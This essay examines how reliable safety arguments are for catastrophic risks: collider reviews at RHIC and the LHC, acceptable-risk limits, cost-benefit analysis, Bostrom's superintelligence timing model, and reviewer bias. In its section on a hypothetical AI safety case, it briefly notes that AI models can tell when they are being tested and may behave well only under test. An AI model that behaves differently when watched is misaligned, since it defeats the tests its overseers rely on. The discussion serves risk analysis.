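Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2% of the time. Like risk analysts, they know that a mistake could kill someone, but they have less time to check. Ord and colleagues therefore suggest a lower rate for risk analysts, about one error per thousand simple calculations. Even low rates add up in a long argument. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in Dar and colleagues' argument that strangelets from RHIC would be harmless. The chance of at least one error is 0.3% if each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, and about 3% if each has a 1 in 1,000 chance.

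In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, García-Berthou and Alcaraz found that about 11% of statistical results did not match the numbers they came from. Many of these errors were trivial. Jeng (2006), in *Error in statistical tests of error in statistical tests*, points out that 3 of the 21 errors in *Nature* came from one small table, which gave a value as 0.001 where its authors presumably meant "less than 0.001". Jeng also found that García-Berthou and Alcaraz had used an invalid test for their other main result. By then people had opened their article more than 25,000 times, according to Phillips, MacLehose and Kaufman (2008) in *(Errors in statistical tests)3*. Phillips and colleagues add that everyone in the exchange, themselves included, had missed a further problem.

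A larger study, *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, found at least one inconsistent result in about half of 16,695 articles. Only 12.9% contained a gross inconsistency, which could change whether a finding counted as statistically significant. The 12.9% figure is the better guide for a safety review, where what matters is whether an error changes the conclusion.

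#### Papers on AI

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used the language model GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in 2,500 papers from three leading AI venues. It flagged an average of 4.66 per paper. Between 24% and 36% of papers, depending on the venue, had at least one potentially substantive mistake, such as an invalid proof or a wrong formula in a main result.

Such counts deserve caution. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) reports that three other models flagged "clear errors" in most of the published articles they read, and that the number depended much more on the model than on the journal. The figures from Bianchi and colleagues are better supported because people checked 316 of the flagged mistakes and confirmed 263. Their tool missed 40% of the errors they planted as a test, so it probably overlooked real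 ones too. But they count mistakes that would only confuse a reader as "substantive", and many of these would not overturn a paper's conclusion.

#### Measurements in physics

Large disagreements between measurements are also more common in physics than expected, according to *Not Normal* (Bailey 2016), which compared 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in physics, medicine and other fields. If scientists judged their uncertainties correctly and errors followed a bell curve, two measurements of the same quantity would differ by more than five standard uncertainties about six times in ten million. They differed by that much in 2.4% of comparisons in particle physics and 3.3% in nuclear physics, at least 40,000 times as often as expected.

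A disagreement between two measurements is much less serious than a failed safety argument. But Bailey's result is directly relevant to claims of one-in-a-billion risk, because it shows that physicists can misjudge the probability of a large error by a factor of tens of thousands. None of these studies measures exactly how often safety arguments have serious flaws, but together they suggest that one in a thousand is an optimistic estimate for a long argument.

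### Objections to the formula

When a report puts a risk at one in a billion, an unknown error could mean that the true risk is much higher, but there is almost no room for it to be lower. Ord and colleagues accept the objection that, for ordinary risks, such an error could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower than reported.

This reply works only if a flawed argument would leave a risk well above one in a billion, which it may not. Some flaws overstate the risk. The Los Alamos theorists assumed far too much nitrogen fusion, and correcting that mistake made the atmosphere look safer. The Brookhaven panel likewise argued that a gap in the evidence from the Moon does not make strangelets easier to produce. The strength of the objection therefore depends on P(*X*|¬*A*), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed.

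Critics can fairly call that number guesswork. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what it should be for colliders, yet their example depends on it almost entirely. If the number were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the full probability would be two in a billion, only double the report's figure.

Ord and colleagues work backwards from an acceptable level of risk. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running the LHC, and the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw must then be below 0.15%. They think it would be too bold to assume such a low figure without a substantive argument, and conclude that CERN's safety report should not have been the final word.

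Asking reviewers for that argument is reasonable, because they know best what evidence would remain if their main argument failed. The collider physicists could probably have supplied one. They had a separate theoretical reason to doubt each condition for a strangelet disaster, and most of those reasons would still hold if they were wrong about cosmic rays. But they did not estimate how much risk would remain in that case, so a reader of their reports could not tell whether it was below 0.15%.

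Others object that such doubt never ends, since nobody can prove beyond all doubt that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do so, which makes *not* dropping it look just as dangerous, and the two risks cancel out. This reply works for pencils, but with a new kind of experiment, someone still has to judge when a feared mechanism is plausible enough to count, and the formula does not help with that. The doubt only has to be small enough for the stakes, though the formula does not determine how small that is.

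The formula also applies to the paper that proposed it. Even if there is a 90% chance that Ord and colleagues are wrong and that people should take safety reports at face value, the risk in their example is about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure of one in a billion.

### What a second argument adds

The best way to reduce the doubt is to find a second argument that would hold even if the first failed. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

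Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano's black-hole study for this reason. Microscopic black holes should evaporate. If they didn't, they should keep their electric charge, and the Earth's survival would then be evidence of safety. If they lost their charge too, white dwarfs would still provide evidence. The conclusion is wrong only if all three arguments fail.

The gain from a second argument shrinks quickly when the two share an assumption. Suppose each argument still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, but a tenth of that chance comes from the shared assumption. Both will then be flawed about 1 time in 10,000, a hundred times as often as if they were independent. Adding more arguments that rely on the same assumption could not bring the figure below 1 in 10,000.

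The collider reviewers made an assumption of this kind when they treated the Earth's long survival as evidence that cosmic-ray collisions are harmless. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so they would see the same evidence even if most planets had been destroyed. They corrected the argument by considering when planets form. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. They put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The flaw turned out to be harmless, but the reviewers did not know that when they relied on the argument.

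Agreement between two answers can also mislead. Kelvin's estimates for the ages of the Sun and the Earth agreed well, which undoubtedly made him more confident, according to American Scientist. Both calculations assumed that there was no undiscovered source of energy. That assumption made his estimate for the Sun wrong, but his estimate for the Earth was wrong mainly because he had ignored churning rock inside the planet.

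Having someone recheck an argument is easier than finding a new one, but it achieves less. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI reviewers on astrophysics and machine learning papers with planted errors. The two best reviewers found between 61% and 81% of the errors, and the weakest found fewer than 5%. Even a reviewer who catches 80% of errors reduces the chance of an undetected one only fivefold. Ord and colleagues hope that independent replication, separate models and a red team could often reduce the chance of error by several orders of magnitude. A thousandfold reduction from checking alone would require checkers who missed only one flaw in a thousand, so most of the improvement would have to come from separate arguments.

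### A safety case for recursive self-improvement

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) contrasts two kinds of argument an AI developer might make. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system is not capable enough to do serious harm, for example because it falls short of certain capability thresholds. In a control argument, the developer claims that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the system were capable of it. Inability arguments suit recursive self-improvement (RSI) badly, because RSI is meant to make each system more capable than the last. The developer would probably need a control argument that also covered successors nobody had built yet.

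The numbers that follow are invented to show how the formula behaves, and are not estimates. Suppose there is an 85% chance that the theory behind the safety case is adequate, a 95% chance that the model is adequate if the theory is, and a 99% chance that the calculations are correct. Multiplying these gives an 80% chance that the argument is sound and a 20% chance that it is flawed. Suppose also that the safety case puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a thousand, and that the risk would be one in ten if the argument were flawed. Then

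P(*X*) = (0.001 × 0.8) + (0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 0.021

or about 2%. Other assumptions give different totals. In each row of this table, the risk is one in a thousand if the argument is sound.

| Illustrative assumptions | Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of catastrophe if it is flawed | Full probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 5% | 1% | 0.15% |
| Middle | 20% | 10% | 2.1% |
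| Unfavourable | 50% | 20% | 10% |

Even the favourable case comes to more than a thousand in a million. A developer starting RSI would lack the well-tested theory and natural experiments that let collider physicists argue that a risk is tiny. The 20% in the middle row is slightly below the share of AI papers in which Bianchi and colleagues found a potentially substantive mistake. A safety case would presumably get more scrutiny than a conference paper, but it would also have to predict how systems that haven't been built will behave, which few papers attempt.

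The 10% chance of catastrophe given a flaw is a guess, but a developer who wants to use a much lower figure needs a reason for it. That reason cannot be that people would notice the problem and stop the process, because they cannot reliably do so after a launch.

Under the middle assumptions, some improvements to the safety case would barely reduce the estimated risk. If the developer proved that catastrophe was impossible whenever the argument was sound, the total probability of catastrophe would still be 2%. If AI checkers removed every calculation error, the chance of a flawed argument would fall only from 20% to 19%, because most of the doubt comes from the theory, which checkers cannot repair by rereading the safety case.

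Adding arguments would help more. To bring the risk from flawed arguments down to one in a million, the chance that every argument fails must be at most 1 in 100,000, which takes eight fully independent arguments if each has a 20% chance of failing. The arguments are unlikely to be independent, because most evidence about an AI system's behaviour comes from tests, and so depends on the system behaving the same way after launch as it did under test. That assumption is doubtful, because AI models can increasingly tell when someone is testing them. If the assumption had even a 5% chance of being false, and its failure undermined all the arguments, the risk could not fall below 0.5% however many more the developer added.

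## Risk analysis: how small a chance of catastrophe is small enough?

Even after reviewers have carefully estimated a risk, someone still has to decide whether it is small enough to take. Dar and colleagues called their collider bound of 2 in 100 million "safe and stringent", but by Kent's calculation it allows 120 expected deaths among the six billion people then alive. The loosest bound in Brookhaven's revised paper, 1 in 100,000, allows 60,000 expected deaths. The table repeats the calculation for today's population and adds the limit that Compton reportedly set for the first atomic bomb test.

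| Figure | Chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths among 6 billion | Expected deaths among 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven's tightest lunar bound for strangelets | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Dar and colleagues' main bound | 2 in 100 million | 120 | 160 |
| Compton's reported limit | 3 in a million | 18,000 | 24,000 |
| Brookhaven's loosest bound | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 | 80,000 |

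The world had only about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so Compton's figure then meant about 7,000 expected deaths.

Not everyone accepts this kind of calculation. A chance of 2 in 100 million is close to an American's chance of dying in a shark attack in a given year, a risk that hardly anyone worries about. Kent quotes Alvaro De Rújula, one of the physicists who derived the bound, as saying it is "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population.

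Kent defends the calculation with two standard principles. Losing N lives is at least N times as bad as losing one, and a gamble is no better than getting its average result for certain. They imply that a 2 in 100 million chance of killing six billion people is at least as bad as certainly killing 120. He thinks no government would have approved the Brookhaven collider if it had been certain to kill 120 bystanders, and guesses that most people would set the limit somewhere below ten certain deaths.

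A better reason to be careful with the figure of 120 is that the probability behind it reflects people's ignorance of the laws of nature. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (Kapusta, 2008) compares the odds with those of a lottery. Somebody eventually wins a lottery, but a collider may be unable to destroy the Earth however long it runs. Kent deliberately treats the bound as if it were the true risk, to see whether it would be reassuring without the theoretical arguments.

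### From nuclear waste to one in a thousand trillion

Kent looked for a limit in what regulators already demand elsewhere. Britain's National Radiological Protection Board wanted operators of nuclear waste sites to keep reducing the risk of serious harm to the people most exposed, usually between a few and a few hundred, until it was below one in a million per year. A typical accident would kill fewer than ten people, and Kent takes five as a representative number.

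A one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing five people comes to five millionths of a death per year. For an accident that would kill six billion people, the probability that gives the same expected deaths is

(5 × 10<sup>−6</sup>) / (6 × 10<sup>9</sup>) ≈ 10<sup>−15</sup> per year

or about one in a thousand trillion. Dar and colleagues' bound, spread over the collider's ten years, is two million times higher.

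This counts only people alive now. Kent then supposes that Earth could support ten billion people at a time for another billion years, with each person living a century. That makes 10<sup>17</sup> future lives, about ten million times the present population, and lowers the limit to 10<sup>−22</sup> per year. In support, he cites the radiation board's rule that future people deserve at least as much protection as present ones. But that rule protects people who will one day live near the waste. It does not imply that people who never come to exist have lost anything, and Kent concedes that it is hard to say who would bear the loss.

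Critics object that these limits are "impossibly Utopian" and would stop far more than colliders. The possibility that a safety argument is flawed strengthens their objection. If that possibility is one in a thousand, an experiment meets the limit of 10<sup>−15</sup> only if the chance of disaster given a flaw is below one in a trillion, a figure nobody could defend for a new kind of experiment.

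Kent replies that the objectors give up too early, and that if the extra work needed to tighten a bound delays or prevents some interesting experiments, people should accept the loss. He would reconsider the limit if it proved impossible to apply consistently. His reply is a good argument for doing the extra work, but it does not show that any amount of work could bring a bound down to 10<sup>−15</sup>. Applied strictly, the limit bans every experiment for which someone can describe a plausible route to extinction, and anyone who wants that should defend the limit as a ban.

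Some officials at CERN and Brookhaven discussed a more permissive standard, the "asteroid test", which accepts an artificial risk if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid. Kent puts that natural risk at roughly one in a billion per year. He objects that a larger natural risk does not excuse an artificial one. Everyone alive will die within about 120 years anyway, but nobody would excuse an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year on the grounds that far more people die naturally.

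The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck raise a further problem with the test. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, they argue that conventional cost-benefit analysis can fail when society faces several possible catastrophes. In their model, the other dangers raise the amount society should pay to avert any one of them, so the threat from asteroids, for example, would be a reason to take more care over a new risk.

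### Posner's cost-benefit analysis

Kent's limit does not account for an experiment's possible benefits. He admits that this criticism is partly fair, since a collider could contribute to a discovery that saves many lives, and the chance of that need not be small compared with 10<sup>−15</sup>. The American judge Richard Posner tried to weigh both benefits and risks in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. *The Big One*, Parson's (2007) review of the book, sets out Posner's calculation for the Brookhaven collider.

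Posner values each life at $50,000 and doubles the six billion deaths to allow for future people, so he puts the cost of the end of the world at $600 trillion. He assumes a one-in-ten-million chance of disaster in each of ten years. Discounted at 3% a year, the expected loss has a present value of about $500 million. The collider's net benefit is $400 million without this loss, so including it gives the project a net loss of $100 million.

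The $50,000 value of a life is the strangest number in the calculation. Posner accepts the usual value of a few million dollars for ordinary risks, but divides it by a hundred when the chance of death is below one in a million. This is nearly the reverse of Kent's principle that a huge loss deserves at least proportional weight. Parson finds none of Posner's reasons persuasive, and shows how easily other defensible inputs change the answer. This table does the same, with a conventional value of life added.

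| Yearly chance of disaster | Cost of the risk at $50,000 a life | Cost of the risk at $5 million a life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | $500 million (reject) | $50 billion (reject) |
| 1 in 500 million | $10 million (build) | $1 billion (reject) |
| 1 in 500 billion | $10,000 (build) | $1 million (build) |

The lower two probabilities come from bounds that physicists published, and Posner's figure is a compromise between such bounds. Whether to build the collider depends on which probability is used, and cost-benefit analysis provides no way to choose among them. Parson suspects that officials would decide on other grounds and construct the numbers afterwards.

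The method works better for asteroids, because astronomers can count them. Posner divides what society spends each year on avoiding a disaster by what the disaster would cost, to find the yearly probability that would justify the spending. When he wrote, society spent about $4 million a year on the asteroid threat. An asteroid two kilometres wide might kill 1.5 billion people, a loss of $3 quadrillion at $2 million a life. The spending would be justified if such an impact happened about once in 800 million years, but the estimated rate is once in 250,000 years. Even if each life were valued at a hundredth as much, the implied probability would be about 30 times too low.

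Parson notes that this comparison doesn't show whether extra money would reduce the risk, and for a collider the only obvious way to reduce it is to restrict the research. Posner (2006), in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, also insists on matching the annual cost of protection against tsunamis with the annual expected loss. That suits recurring dangers, but a launch happens once, so its whole risk must be weighed against its whole benefit.

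Posner did not want scientists to make these calculations alone. Kapusta quotes his proposal for a federal board that would review research in fields such as high-energy physics. The board would forbid any project that posed an "undue risk to human survival", though it would still have to decide how much risk was undue.

### Precaution and the value of waiting

Posner's calculation compares building the collider with not building it, but people can often wait. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein accounts for waiting in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). He proposes that when a harm is irreversible and regulators do not know how large or likely it is, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. When the worst outcome is catastrophic, he would also have them take special precautions against it. Neither principle includes a number, so regulators still have to decide how much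 to pay.

The word "irreversible" also needs defining, because time never runs backwards and every loss is in a sense permanent. *Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010) distinguishes two meanings. An irreversible act may destroy flexibility that people would have wanted once they knew more, or it may destroy something unique. Human extinction would do both. The distinction matters when research stops producing useful information, because there is then nothing to gain by waiting to learn more, but people might still refuse to risk something irreplaceable.

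The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the argument about flexibility in 1974, for a choice between preserving a natural area and developing it. Development cannot be undone, while preserving the land keeps both options open. So if better information is coming, a positive expected benefit is not enough to justify developing now, even for a decision-maker who is not averse to risk.

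Suppose a launch is worth 100 units if the system is safe and costs 1,000 if it is not, and there is a 5% chance that it is unsafe. Launching now has an expected value of

(0.95 × 100) − (0.05 × 1,000) = 45

A simple cost-benefit test would approve it. Now suppose that waiting a year reduces the benefit to 90 but allows a test that catches 80% of unsafe systems and never rejects a safe one. If the developer cancels the launch when the test fails, the expected value is

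(0.95 × 90) − (0.05 × 0.2 × 1,000) = 75.5

Waiting is worth 30.5 units more than launching now, which also looked worthwhile. If the test caught nothing, waiting would reduce the value to 35.5 units. In this example, the test has to catch at least 19% of unsafe systems to justify the delay.

The case for waiting therefore depends on what people expect to learn and whether they would act on it. A year of testing is worth little if the AI system behaves well only during tests, or if the developer intends to launch regardless of the result. But learning would be harder still after an intelligence explosion had begun. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) imagines a century of technological change happening in a decade, and calculates that at that pace the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

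### When delay costs lives

Delaying a collider costs some money and postpones some discoveries, but delaying a technology that would save lives does far more harm. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes this argument about AI that far exceeds human abilities. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that shared human goals could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares launching it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

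His simplest model makes four assumptions:

- Only people who are alive now count.
- Without superintelligence, they have an average of 40 years left.
- After a successful launch, their yearly risk of death stays at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years.
- A failed launch kills everyone immediately.

If *x* is the chance of failure, launching raises average life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which puts the limit for *x* at 97%. Bostrom does not recommend taking a risk that high. The limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. If instead people valued future years less, by 3% for each year of delay, the original 97% would fall to about 44%.

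Bostrom then lets the developer wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let *m*<sub>0</sub> be the yearly death rate now (1/40), *m*<sub>1</sub> the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* the rate at which research reduces the risk of failure. Rearranging his formula shows that average life expectancy is highest if the launch takes place when the risk has fallen to

(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*)

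| Reduction in risk each year | Risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

In the model, the acceptable risk is lower when safety research advances faster, because each year of waiting reduces the risk more. Even so, a 19% chance of killing eight billion people comes to about 1.5 billion expected deaths.

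In later versions, Bostrom assumes that safety research will speed up once researchers can study the finished system. He therefore tends to favour building the system quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. When he adds safety tests, he finds that a rule basing the deployment date on their results does better than a date fixed in advance. He warns that a badly designed pause could drive the work to less careful countries or turn into a permanent ban.

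#### How large the cost of delay is

The model probably overstates the harm of a short delay. A death rate of 1/40 means that 2.5% of people die each year, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the world's population a year. Using this lower rate changes the 19% in the table to about 6%. The true figure would lie between the two, since people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.

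We can also use the lower rate to check any claim that delay leads to more deaths. Even if superintelligence ended all deaths at once, about 62 million people would die during a year's delay, roughly the expected number of deaths from a 0.8% chance of killing everyone. So if another year of safety work would reduce the chance of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points, launching now would cause more expected deaths than waiting, even without counting future generations.

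Assuming that superintelligence would end death immediately is also optimistic. Bostrom himself expects medical advances from AI just short of superintelligence to take time, because treatments need clinical trials and then have to reach billions of people. Superintelligence might shorten those steps, but it would have to almost eliminate them for delay to cause 62 million deaths a year. Bostrom adds that if medicine could greatly slow ageing without superintelligence, a much longer wait would be acceptable.

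#### Future people and the wishes of present ones

The most common reply is that Bostrom leaves out future generations. In 2003 he himself concluded that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, considers humanity's survival instead of individual life expectancy. Waiting is still risky in this model, because something else might destroy civilisation first. Under the model, it is therefore best to wait as long as another year of safety work improves humanity's odds of survival by more than the other dangers reduce them.

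Suppose those other dangers have a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending civilisation each year, and that safety work cuts the launch risk by 10% a year. It is then best to launch when the risk has fallen to about 1%, instead of 19%. If the risk starts at 50%, that would take about 38 years instead of nine. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warns that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

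In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic argued that the same reasoning would have justified every earlier generation in risking everything for a small chance of immortality, and that humanity would probably be extinct if they had done so. Another commenter defended the paper's focus on living people, arguing that falling birth rates and ordinary spending show how little most people care about distant descendants. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse that narrow view all things considered, but thought it worth working out as one part of a more complex view.

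Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that most people would not accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse to live to 1,000. If he is right, Bostrom's averages describe a bargain the people concerned would refuse. Haggstrom also complains that Bostrom's paper does not address consent, which risk analysis cannot supply.

### Whose values set the limit

The standards' limits differ by more than twenty powers of ten. Posner's limit in this table is the yearly risk at which the collider's $400 million net benefit would disappear.

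| Standard | What it counts | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency with radiation rules | Deaths among people alive now | 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> a year |
| The same, with future generations | Present and future lives | 1 in 10<sup>22</sup> a year |
| Asteroid test | Comparison with a natural risk | About 1 in a billion a year |
| Posner's sum for the collider | Money, at $50,000 a life | About 1 in 12 million a year |
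| The same, at $5 million a life | Money | About 1 in 1.2 billion a year |
| Binder's model, illustrative figures | Humanity's survival | About 1% at launch |
| Bostrom's model, 10% yearly progress | Years of life for people alive now | 19% at launch |

This range partly reflects differences between the technologies. Kent's stricter limits and Bostrom's far looser one are less contradictory than they look, because the technology Bostrom considers might prevent 170,000 deaths a day and a collider would not. Someone could consistently reject a one-in-a-billion risk from a physics experiment and accept a much larger one from a technology that would save billions of people. They would need good evidence that the technology would save those people and that waiting would not make it much safer.

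Risk analysis is good at exposing inconsistencies of this kind. An official might accept a 2 in 100 million chance of extinction but never approve an experiment certain to kill 160 people. That official has to change one of those judgements or explain why they differ. A developer who counts the lives that AI might save also has to count the lives that another year of safety work might save.

The other differences come from value judgments that better data would not settle, such as whether people who might never exist should count, or whether a thousand extra years for one person can make up for another's early death. Bostrom notes that even among people alive now, the old and the sick have more to gain from an early launch than the young and healthy, so an average hides a conflict between them.

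Kent recommends agreeing on acceptable risk limits well before anyone proposes a particular experiment, and involving experts who have no stake in it. Otherwise, people who already want to go ahead can choose whichever of the many defensible standards their risk estimate meets.

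## Studies of reviewers: who chose them and what they stood to gain

Even if everyone agreed on a risk limit in advance, someone would still have to judge whether an experiment met it. For both colliders, the laboratory that wanted to run the machine commissioned the reviews, and many of the reviewers worked there or hoped to use the results.

### Who sat on the panels

| Review | Who asked for it | Reviewers' ties to the project |
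|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven, 1999 | The laboratory's director | None of the four worked at Brookhaven, but all reportedly wanted to take part or use the results |
| CERN, 2003 | The laboratory's director-general | One of the six worked at CERN |
| CERN safety group, 2008 | The laboratory's management | At least four of the five worked at CERN |
| Check on the 2008 report | The president of CERN's Council | Five physicists, acting for the committee that advises the Council |

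Accounts of the Brookhaven panel's ties to RHIC differ. *The Black Hole Case* wrongly describes three of its four members as experimental physicists who planned to work at RHIC and later did; two of the four, Jaffe and Wilczek, are theorists. Johnson's later article, *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, cites Posner for the looser claim that every member either planned to join the experiments or wanted the results for theoretical work. This is plausible, since RHIC would test theories that Jaffe and Wilczek had helped develop about the force between quarks.

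CERN called its 2003 panel independent but never described the 2008 group that way. Steven Giddings, who co-wrote the black-hole study that the 2008 report relied on, worked at the University of California. But according to *The Black Hole Case*, CERN had accepted him in 2006 for a visiting post, which he held in 2009.

These reviewers were free to conclude that a collider was unsafe, but some had expressed a view before their review was finished. In August 1999, while the Brookhaven panel was still at work, Jaffe spoke to MIT's student newspaper about how a director should respond to "an absurd safety question". Wilczek had called a strangelet disaster "not plausible" before he joined the panel. Both may well have been right, and experts will have opinions about their own subject, but people who find a question absurd are unlikely to search hard for a reason to take it seriously.

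### Four sources of bias

The most familiar problem is that reviewers may have money or careers at stake. *The Black Hole Case* considers a physicist who privately doubts that a machine is safe. If she speaks up and the machine runs safely, colleagues laugh at her. If she gets it cancelled, they blame her for ruining the best experiment in a generation, and she can never prove she was right. She loses nothing by staying silent unless the disaster happens, in which case nobody would survive to blame her.

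There is a little evidence of such pressure. In 1957 the head of Brookhaven's physics department wrote that he must deny use of its accelerator to anyone whose temperament might harm "the cooperative spirit", however good a physicist they were, but he was writing about teamwork, four decades before RHIC. Better evidence comes from 2000, when the physicist Francesco Calogero published a critique of the RHIC reviews and thanked several colleagues without naming them, apparently to spare them any association with it.

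A project that picks its own reviewers can bias the panel even if every member is honest. Suppose one in five qualified physicists thinks an experiment needs more checking. A panel of four picked at random would include at least one of these doubters 59% of the time. A director who picks people known for sound judgement, and who thinks doubters lack it, would include none. The panel would then be unanimous, and outsiders would take its agreement as a sign of strong evidence.

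People from different institutions can still share their discipline's assumptions. In the late 1930s Oppenheimer gave several theoretical reasons why uranium nuclei could not split, and changed his mind only when a colleague showed him the signals in a laboratory. The anthropologist Sharon Traweek, who studied particle physicists, found that a Stanford accelerator laboratory treated people who disagreed with its policies as lacking information that it would supply. A critic treated this way is given an explanation instead of the investigation she wants.

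Reviewers may also fear feeding public alarm. Jaffe explained that if Brookhaven's director ignored the question, people would accuse him of carelessness, but if he appointed a panel, they would conclude that the danger was real. The fear had some basis, since staff at the LHC later received death threats. But this fear gives reviewers a reason to write for worried readers instead of for whoever has to decide.

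Calogero thought the risk from RHIC was "tiny", yet he complained that the physicists seemed "more concerned with the public relations impact" than with objectivity. According to Kent, Calogero also argued that such reassurance damages the credibility of all scientists on questions of risk, which makes later public debate less rational. Kent adds that when scientists call a risk low without comparing it with any existing limit, the public may reasonably suspect them of defending a decision already made.

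This is partly why Kent wants limits agreed in advance and wants experts with no stake to be involved, though he does not ask for those with a stake to be excluded. He objects to letting the people who run a facility choose scientists whose personal views then determine how much risk is acceptable.

### Sponsorship and results in medicine

Nobody can repeat a collider review a hundred times with different reviewers, but medical researchers can make a similar comparison. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes the usual method, which is to collect trials of one class of drug, or in one area of medicine, and compare those that industry funded with the rest.

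Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combined 75 papers of this kind, which together compared more than 8,000 trials. In this table, a ratio above 1 means the outcome was more common in industry-sponsored studies.

| Outcome | Ratio | 95% confidence interval | Quality of evidence, where rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product worked | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | Moderate |
| The overall conclusion favoured the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | Low |
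| Results on harms favoured the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | Very low |
| The conclusion agreed with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | Not stated |

If 50 of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, the first ratio implies that about 64 of 100 sponsored studies would. The figure for harms is the closest parallel to a safety review, but it comes from only four papers and is too uncertain to show a difference in either direction.

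The sponsored studies were as good as the others on most standard measures of quality, and better at hiding who was receiving which treatment. Cochrane concludes that the bias is real but the usual checks do not detect it.

Later evidence points the same way. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 trials with at least some industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor's product in 92% of trials funded only by industry and in 80% of those with mixed funding. Unfavourable results were therefore less than half as common when industry was the only funder (8% against 20%). This second comparison is more worrying than the first for anyone planning a safety review, because such a review is meant to catch the rare experiment that should not go ahead.

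Nobody assigned sponsors to trials at random, which is an important weakness of these studies. Companies may pay mainly for trials of drugs that already look promising, in which case some of the difference would reflect good choices rather than bias. The comparison with colliders is also loose. A drug company profits directly from a favourable result, while a physicist gains knowledge and perhaps a better career. A trial also produces data on patients, whereas a collider panel produces an argument, so it would be wrong to apply the 1.27 figure to physicists.

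Something like this mismatch between results and conclusions also happened at CERN, where the wording became more confident as the claim passed from the people who had done the calculation to later reviewers. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever" from black holes. The safety group that relied on their paper wrote of "no conceivable danger", and the committee that checked the group's report said the work excluded "any possibility" of danger. Somewhat stronger wording was reasonable, because the later reviewers could add older arguments to the new one, but no argument about untested physics excludes every possibility.

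### The case for insiders

Defenders of the panels can point out that few other people could have done the work, and CERN's record supports them. The mostly outside panel of 2003 relied on Hawking radiation, whereas the CERN group of 2008 had an argument that did not need it. The less independent review was clearly better, though outsiders helped bring it about. The physicist William Unruh, an authority on Hawking radiation, questioned in 2004 whether real black holes emit it, and CERN set up the 2008 group after inquiries from journalists and the public.

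Arthur Compton's decision in 1942 is an extreme case of relying on insiders. He let Fermi build the first nuclear reactor under the stands of a football field at the University of Chicago, and chose not to tell the university's president, a lawyer. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* recounts Compton's later explanation that the president could only have said no, "And this answer would have been wrong." The reactor ran safely, and Compton certainly understood it better than the president did. But he avoided asking because he expected a refusal, and a review that leaves people out for that reason can only approve.

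Outsiders make mistakes too. Otto Rössler, a pioneer of chaos theory, calculated that black holes from the LHC might destroy the Earth a little over five years after it reached full energy. A specialist in gravity found his argument invalid, and the machine has run close to full energy since 2015. Kent misquoted one of Brookhaven's bounds as 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. Johnson, a lawyer, repeated the error but later found it when trying to derive the number, and wrote to Kent, who corrected it in 2015, more than a decade after publication.

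Outsiders sometimes have ties too. Kent thanks CERN for financial support in the same paper that criticises its physicists. The support evidently did not stop him from criticising them, so a financial tie alone is not enough reason to dismiss what someone writes.

The defenders also argue that reviewers and their children would die with everyone else. This gives reviewers a strong reason to prevent a disaster they think likely, but a much weaker one to prevent a disaster they think unlikely. A 1 in 100,000 chance of death is roughly the risk of a parachute jump, which many people take for fun, and a physicist could sensibly accept it for the experiment of a lifetime. But the same chance of killing everyone alive amounts to 80,000 expected deaths, as with Brookhaven's loosest bound.

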